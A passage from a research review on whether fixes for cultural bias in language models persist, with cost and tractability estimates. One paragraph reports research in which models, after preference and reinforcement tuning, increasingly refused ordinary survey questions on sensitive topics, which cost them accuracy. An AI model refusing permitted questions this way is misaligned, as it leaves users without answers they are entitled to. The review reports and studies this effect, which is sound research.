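The survival figures do not show that models get worse as a conversation goes on, although Zheng and colleagues describe the problem as cultural drift. A model with a constant 67% chance of respecting constraints in each turn would get through five turns without a violation only 13% of the time (0.666⁵). Qwen's actual figure in English was 31%, which suggests that it broke some constraints repeatedly and others hardly ever.

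Their remedy gives the model a written memory of the user's background and constraints, which it updates after every turn. They also trained the model with separate rewards for its reply, for noticing mistakes and for correcting them. The table shows the share of constraints that still held after five turns in which they applied.

| Model | English, before | English, after | Local language, before | Local language, after |
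|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.5% | 42.3% | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9% | 53.1% | 13.6% | 40.6% |
| SEA-LION-v4-8B | 25.6% | 35.9% | 25.6% | 39.0% |

Most of the gain came from the memory and brief training in how to use it, which together accounted for 28.2 of the 31.2 points for Llama in English. The memory did much less to prevent replies that flatly contradicted a constraint, which became clearly rarer only after the training with rewards. This gain carried over to longer conversations, although the training used only short ones.

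Training on single replies transferred poorly to conversations. Zheng and colleagues also tested CulFiT, an earlier method that rewards individual replies for being culturally appropriate. In local-language conversations, the Llama model trained with it did worse than the untuned one on all seven measures of consistency.

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) also found that an external memory helped models keep adapting. It tested six open-weight models, which had to infer the unstated norms of five cultures by interacting with others. Updating the memory after each session worked better than updating it after each turn. Smaller models sometimes identified a norm but failed to follow it.

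None of this shows whether a sentence such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" still works after 50 messages. The closest evidence concerns fictional characters. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues told seven models to play characters such as HAL 9000 and generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue off at ten points and asked test questions there. As the dialogues got longer, the answers became less like the character's and more like those the same model gave without a role.

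The roles faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they asked the character about itself. This is discouraging for a company that names the user's country in a system prompt, since most of its users want practical help. But the dialogues were longer than nearly all real ones, and a nationality may fade at a different rate from a film character. Researchers could easily test this by asking the ten map questions at several points in a long chat.

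### Later training

Several papers on cultural tuning include tests for forgetting, but these measure whether the tuning damages other abilities. Li and colleagues checked CultureLLM on reasoning and mathematics, and *CulturePark* (2024) describes a similar check on 21 reasoning tasks. Both suggest that cultural data may even help. *CultureVLM* (2025) reports little change on general questions about images. These tests don't show whether cultural gains survive later training, which a company would need to know if it tuned a model for Jordan and then trained it to write better code.

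Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence on which stages of training change a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, they trained four Llama and Qwen base models and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers substantially and early. Training the smallest Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the probability neared its peak after 9% of the training. Another common instruction dataset made the same model more supportive of immigration instead. A large round of general fine-tuning could therefore quickly undo an earlier reduction in cultural bias.

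Preference tuning on a standard dataset changed less. On abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO moved the probability of any stance by at most 0.13. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers expressing nearly the same values. They describe the changes as minimal for all three methods they tried, but SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27, which isn't small compared with the earlier 0.38. When they built answer pairs that differed in values, preference tuning could reshape the model's stance.

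Later training can also keep a model from expressing what it has learned. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (*The Alignment Veto*, 2025) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 questions about sensitive subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo refused to answer 9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after DPO and 36% after reinforcement learning. When it did answer, its accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.67 after DPO and then stayed there.

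When a model refused a question, Zahraei and colleagues read the probabilities it assigned to each option to see what it would have answered. Across all the models, these hidden answers were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The gap did not reappear on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, and the models may have refused questions that were easier to predict. Changing the activations that control refusal gave stronger evidence, because it moved the refusal rate anywhere between 0% and 100% and led the models to give the hidden answers.

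An evaluation that counts only answered questions would miss the accuracy lost when models refuse sensitive ones. Asking the model how an average person in the country would respond recovers part of this loss. The loss is avoidable, since GPT-5 refused sensitive questions only slightly more often than harmless ones and had the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions.

The effect of general instruction tuning differs by model. *Whose Norms?* compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning shifted DeepSeek and Mistral toward following cultural norms, and Llama and Qwen toward putting personal preferences first.

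Knowledge from continued pretraining seems to last better. The Swallow models still showed large gains after their Japanese pretraining was followed by instruction tuning. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a model needs such pretraining to follow instructions on subjects specific to Japanese culture. It is unknown whether this knowledge would also survive heavy training in reasoning.

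### When a new version replaces the model

A fine-tuned model or a steering vector is specific to one set of weights, so a developer has to repeat the work for each new version. The developer can reuse the data but may not see the gain again, as Adilazuarda and colleagues found when they repeated CultureLLM's survey training with a newer Llama.

A newer general-purpose model can also catch up with a regionally adapted one, as an Nvidia model did with the smaller SEA-LION v4.8. Naming the country in the prompt carries over more easily between models, since it reduced the average distance for all five OpenAI models that Tao and colleagues tested.

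### What happens without targeted work

Interventions might become unnecessary if general improvements in models also reduced cultural bias. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether better language skills bring better cultural alignment. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

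The researchers asked each model, in each language, to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write those people's answers. They never named a country. Another model counted how many of the invented people were in favour, and the researchers correlated these shares with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

Gemma models with better language skills matched local opinion better in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, the relationship was clearly positive only in English, close to zero in Danish and significantly negative in Dutch. The published version adds the OLMo models, whose results Rystrøm and colleagues also found inconsistent. No correlation with a population's opinions was much above 0.4.

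The best predictor of alignment was whether a model gave similar answers when asked again. Some of the apparent progress between models may therefore be a reduction in noise. In Dutch, five of the six Gemma and OpenAI models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of local people. Three did so in Danish and none in Portuguese.

With only three models per family in the main comparison, one unusual model could change a trend. Denmark and the Netherlands are fairly close to the models' default values, so the results provide little evidence about Jordan or Nigeria.

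Default values also moved little in other comparisons. When Tao and colleagues tested models without a country prompt, GPT-4o's values were on average no closer to those of the world's countries than GPT-3's had been four years earlier. Nguyen and Ahmad placed ten models on the cultural map in 2026, and the models' average position was 0.39 units from GPT-4o's, less than a tenth of GPT-4o's distance from Jordan. Comparing a mixed group with one older model gives weaker evidence than comparing successive releases. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a significant lean toward individualism in GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, though Gemini's was smaller.

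Knowledge has improved more, as the rising scores on local exam questions show, but it still lags behind language skills. *MSQA* tested 21 leading models and found that models can perform well across languages and still have weak cultural knowledge. Letting the models look up documents brought only limited and uneven gains on obscure facts. *CultureScope* (2025) found that longer reasoning does not reliably make up for missing cultural knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage*, fine-tuning for one language improved all five models' command of that language relative to English, but only the Greek and Polish models, not the Persian and Arabic ones, seemed to gain cultural knowledge.

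These comparisons can't show what happens without targeted work, because companies may have worked on cultural bias without announcing it. If they did, the effect on default values has been small.

Opinions within a country also change, so even a fix that lasts in the model can go out of date, and a model tuned on the 2017–2022 survey wave would eventually need new data. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* compared four recent models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with survey results from about 1999 to 2023. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models generally placed it near its latest surveyed position, but the position they gave was several years out of date. They also captured only part of the change over time and rarely reproduced a reversal.

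### Interventions and the five tests

In the table, "supported" means at least one experiment found that the gain held, even if it was small. "Contradicted" means an experiment found no reliable gain, or a loss. Some cells contain both because the result depended on the model or the culture.

| Intervention | New questions | Different tasks | Long conversations | Later training | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
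| Naming the country | Supported | Supported | Untested | Untested | Supported (OpenAI) |
| Steering vectors | Supported | Supported | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Tuning on native speakers' ratings | Supported | Supported (Chinese, Japanese); contradicted (Arabic) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Tuning on preferences from several countries | Untested | Supported (India); contradicted (Brazil) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
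| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Supported | Supported (GPT-3.5); contradicted (Llama) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Training on cultural facts or single replies | Contradicted (Arabic) | Contradicted (Arabic) | Contradicted (Llama, local languages) | Untested | Untested |
| Regional models | Supported (Japanese); contradicted (Thai, Norwegian) | Contradicted (Indian) | Contradicted (SEA-LION) | Supported (Japanese, instruction tuning only) | Contradicted (smaller SEA-LION) |
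| Memory of the conversation, with training | Supported | Untested | Supported | Untested | Untested |

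## What the gains cost and what more effort would buy

When a gain disappears with the next version of a model, a developer has to pay for it again. The price of one experiment therefore says little about what it would take to reduce cultural bias in the models people use. Cause prioritization, the comparison of social problems by how much good extra resources would do, has a measure that fits this larger question better. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on a website for the effective altruism movement, gives it as:

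tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

The entry credits this definition to the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt derived the value of spending one more dollar on a research problem:

value of an extra dollar = k × B ÷ z

B is the benefit of having a solution a year earlier, and z is everything people have spent on the problem so far. The chance that an extra dollar produces the solution is k ÷ z, where k is the tractability. If k is 1/15, spending 1% more raises the chance of a solution by about 0.07 percentage points.

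In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses a version that is easier to picture, the share of the remaining problem that people would solve if they doubled their direct effort. As a guide, it suggests 10% to 100% for a problem where progress is easy and about 1% for one where it is slow. If every doubling solves the same amount, that amount is k × ln 2, so a k of 1/15 means about 5% per doubling.

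A cheap experiment can score poorly on this measure. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model Bielik for 13.6 minutes on one A100, a data-center GPU, which cost about 45 cents at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The average distance across all 63 groups did not fall, so the share of the whole problem solved was about zero.

### What the interventions cost

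Adding a sentence to a prompt costs almost nothing, and training a small adapter costs little more. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's study, testing took longer than training, since collecting the three models' original answers took 48.6 minutes of GPU time. The large expenses are people's time and training on huge amounts of text.

Software can reduce some of the work people do by automating the search for topics on which to train a model. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converts Wikipedia entries in several languages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Entries about mathematics end up close together whatever their language, while those related to *jianghu*, a moral order in ancient China, form a group almost entirely in Chinese. The software keeps groups of at least five entries in which more than 80% are in one language, and a large Qwen model then writes training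 examples about them.

Zeng and colleagues report that their method raised scores on CulturalBench's hard format by 6.03 points and cut the cost of finding topics more than 150-fold. The saving doesn't cover writing the examples or training the model. The method also depends on Wikipedia, so it is least useful for the everyday facts that BLEnD tests, which Wikipedia rarely covers.

| Work | Cost | Basis |
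|---|---|---|
| Naming the country in a prompt | Almost nothing | – |
| Training Bielik on five groups' survey answers | $0.45 | Published GPU time, assumed rent |
| Tuning GPT-3.5 for one culture (CultureLLM) | $6 | Published |
| Searching a million entries for cultural topics | $11.20 with C-Mining, $1,750 with a language model, over $50,000 by hand | Published |
| Rating the answers in CARE | $15,000 to $48,000 | Estimate below |
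| Collecting the choices in Community Alignment | $109,000 to $350,000 | Estimate below |
| Continued pretraining of Latam-GPT | $560,000 | Estimate below |

The last figure is based on the rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With 70 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that is 1.26 × 10²³ operations. An A100 that sustains 125 trillion operations a second would need about 280,000 hours, which would cost $560,000 at $2 an hour. Newer GPUs would probably do the same work for less, but the estimate leaves out salaries, data collection and failed runs.

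A government's budget for a national model would be a poor substitute for such an estimate, because it may also pay for better language skills, computing centers and independence from foreign suppliers. Nobody can say what share goes toward reducing cultural bias.

### The price of a set of ratings

Zhang and colleagues paid the participants in Community Alignment between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. The same rates give a rough price for CARE's 31,700 ratings, if each took one minute:

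31,700 ÷ 60 ≈ 530 hours

530 × $28 ≈ $15,000

530 × $90 ≈ $48,000

Guo and colleagues paid their Chinese and Arabic raters $18 an hour. If the Japanese raters earned the same, the total would be about $9,500. But one minute per rating may be too short, because the raters also had to rank nine answers to each question. At three minutes, the range becomes $44,000 to $143,000.

This money buys ratings in three languages that developers can reuse with any model. When Guo and colleagues tuned four small models on them, the average score moved about 7% of the way to a perfect 10. The estimate leaves out several other costs:

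- **Questions.** Native speakers wrote 646 new questions. The team also went through about 22,400 examples from the Aya dataset to find 2,381 about culture. At a minute each, this would take another 370 hours.
- **Checking.** Nine more people rated answers to 75 questions each, to test whether raters agreed.
- **Computing and deployment.** The team needed eight GPUs for the tuning, and a company would also have to test the model's safety and run it for users.
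- **Repetition.** A new culture needs new ratings, and a new model needs new training and tests.

If developers repeated the tuning for many models and cultures, human checking would cost far more than computing. Suppose they tuned 20 models for each of 100 cultures, then did it again six months later for new versions. At 45 cents each, the 4,000 training runs would cost $1,800 a year. If native speakers spent two minutes checking each of 150 answers from every tuned model, the checks would take 20,000 hours and cost $560,000 to $1.8 million.

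At one minute each, the 233,319 choices in Community Alignment would take about 3,900 hours and cost $109,000 to $350,000. The actual cost was probably several times higher, because participants also wrote prompts, explained their choices, and completed training and attention tests, and other people audited their explanations.

### How returns change with more effort

Cotton-Barratt argues that benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling of resources adds a similar gain. 80,000 Hours considers this the most likely pattern because people take the best opportunities first.

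A simple model shows how this could happen with cultural bias. Suppose a fix costs the same for every community, and the tenth-largest community has a tenth as many users as the largest, the hundredth-largest has a hundredth as many, and so on. If developers start with the largest, going from 10 to 20 communities reaches about as many additional people as going from 100 to 200, at a tenth of the cost.

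Returns could fall faster than that, because small communities probably cost more to serve. They have fewer written sources and potential raters, and models may know too little about them for preference tuning to help. But models also have more room to improve in languages they handle badly. *Task-Aware Culture Management*, the approach in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's average score from 65.1 to 67.6 on detecting hateful and offensive language in Arabic, and from 33.0 to 50.7 on detecting racism and threats in Bengali. These tests measure classification, not values, and some of the Bengali gain may come from better handling of the task.

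Even part of a dataset can help a lot with a single culture. Guo and colleagues report that a quarter of the CARE data can improve a score by 74%. That figure is presumably for one of the smallest models, since the full dataset improved the four main models by at most 29%. More data generally helped further, so their experiment doesn't show when adding data stops helping.

The amount of data needed also depends heavily on the task. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) tested simple text classifiers for African languages. For sorting news by topic, 400 to 800 labelled examples per language were enough to reach 90% to 95% of the best result such a classifier could achieve. Judging the sentiment of social media posts took thousands of examples and still gave poor results. With data from other African languages added, 25 to 100 labelled news examples worked as well as several times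 as many without it, but the added data reduced accuracy once a language had more than a few hundred examples of its own.

Sorting news is much simpler than answering questions about customs, so these numbers don't apply to cultural bias. But they show why a flattening curve is easy to misread. A model that has reached 95% of its own ceiling may still be bad at the task, and only a better model would help.

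Adding more languages has a different effect from adding more data in one language. When Sahu and colleagues added languages to training datasets one at a time, starting with English and then the largest, the share of cultural content soon stopped rising, while the number of places covered kept growing. They describe this as diminishing returns, but a share has to level off eventually, and the total amount of cultural material can keep growing after it does. Each new language could still bring large benefits to the places it adds.

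### From one tuned model to the models people use

A better model helps only the people who use it. The share of the whole problem that a project solves is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of the gap it closes in a model, the share of badly served people whose cultures it covers, and the share of their AI use that goes through that model.

Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on reducing cultural bias, and a project like CARE adds $30,000, or 0.3%, to that total. The project would close 7% of the gap for cultures that include 20% of all badly served people. The 7% comes from a study, but the other numbers are invented.

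If a university releases the tuned model and it handles 0.1% of those people's use, the project solves 0.0014% of the problem. Its tractability is 0.0014 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.005. If a large company makes the same improvement in a model that handles 10% of that use, the project solves 0.14% of the problem and its tractability is about 0.5. With logarithmic returns, doubling all effort would solve about 0.3% of the problem at the university's tractability and 32% at the company's.

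The company's result is optimistic, because its model would probably be much stronger than those Guo and colleagues tuned and might gain less from the same ratings. But the example suggests getting a large developer to adopt an improvement could matter more than making the improvement somewhat bigger or cheaper. There is little evidence on how to get developers to adopt improvements.

### What would have improved anyway

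Much of the work that reduces cultural bias may be done for other reasons. A company that trains a larger model to attract customers may also improve the model's knowledge of Japanese customs. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. It usually counts only direct effort as resources devoted to a problem, and it expects extra direct effort to achieve less where indirect effort already produces most of the progress.

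Work on local knowledge seems likely to duplicate what companies would have achieved anyway. The best models have improved quickly on INCLUDE's exam questions, and larger untuned models beat small tuned ones in CARE. But general progress does not help every language. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 8-billion-parameter one in Arabic but worse in Bengali. Models' default values have changed little, so direct work on values is less likely to duplicate companies' progress.

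Cotton-Barratt accounts for this by comparing research done now with the same research done a year later. If tuning improves a model's answers for Arabic speakers in January, and ordinary progress would have led to the same improvement in December, the tuning gives them eleven months of better answers. If ordinary progress would never have led to it, they benefit for as long as the improvement lasts.

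Researchers could measure the difference by choosing some cultures at random for extra work and following all of them through several model releases. No study has apparently done this. A full estimate of tractability would also need three other things that are missing:

- **The size of the whole problem.** Someone would have to combine values, knowledge and Western defaults on one scale and weight them by the number of people affected. Using a single test instead would be misleading, because narrowly chosen problems tend to look more tractable, as 80,000 Hours warns. Improving a small model's answers about Chinese customs is much easier than reducing cultural bias worldwide.
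- **Current effort.** Large developers do not appear to publish what they spend on cultural bias, so nobody can calculate the percentage increase that a new project represents.
- **The effect of the next increase.** Most experiments compare a small amount of cultural data with none. A company that already collects such data needs to know what the next batch would add.

### The case for high tractability

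The best argument that cultural bias is highly tractable relies on changes inside large AI companies. Many of them already pay people to compare answers, so changing which answers those people see would cost little. Zhang and colleagues made the answers much more varied by adding just one instruction. Models also contain a good deal of information about many cultures that doesn't appear in their default answers, and a company can draw out some of it without collecting new facts. When a company changes a default, everyone who uses the model benefits without writing a better prompt.

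Researchers can also reuse public datasets and tests, which makes later projects cheaper. 80,000 Hours scores problems by expected value, so even a small chance of a large change would count for a lot. If doubling today's effort created a 20% chance of removing half of the problem, the expected reduction would be 10%, which is high on the 80,000 Hours scale.

### The case for low tractability

The strongest argument that cultural bias is hard to reduce is that the gains don't accumulate. Training that brought Bielik closer to some American respondents moved it away from Chinese respondents. Improvements on one test often failed to appear on another, and developers have to repeat much of the work for each new model. General progress in language models may soon provide many of the knowledge gains that are easy to get now. That would leave everyday customs in places with little written material,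 where current methods work worst.

More effort also can't settle whether a model should match a country's average opinion. A company that keeps the substance of its answers the same everywhere, as OpenAI does, would leave part of the measured gap even if closing it were free. On this view, doubling the number of datasets and tuning experiments might solve 1% of the problem or less, because the main obstacles are deciding what counts as an improvement and getting companies to adopt it.
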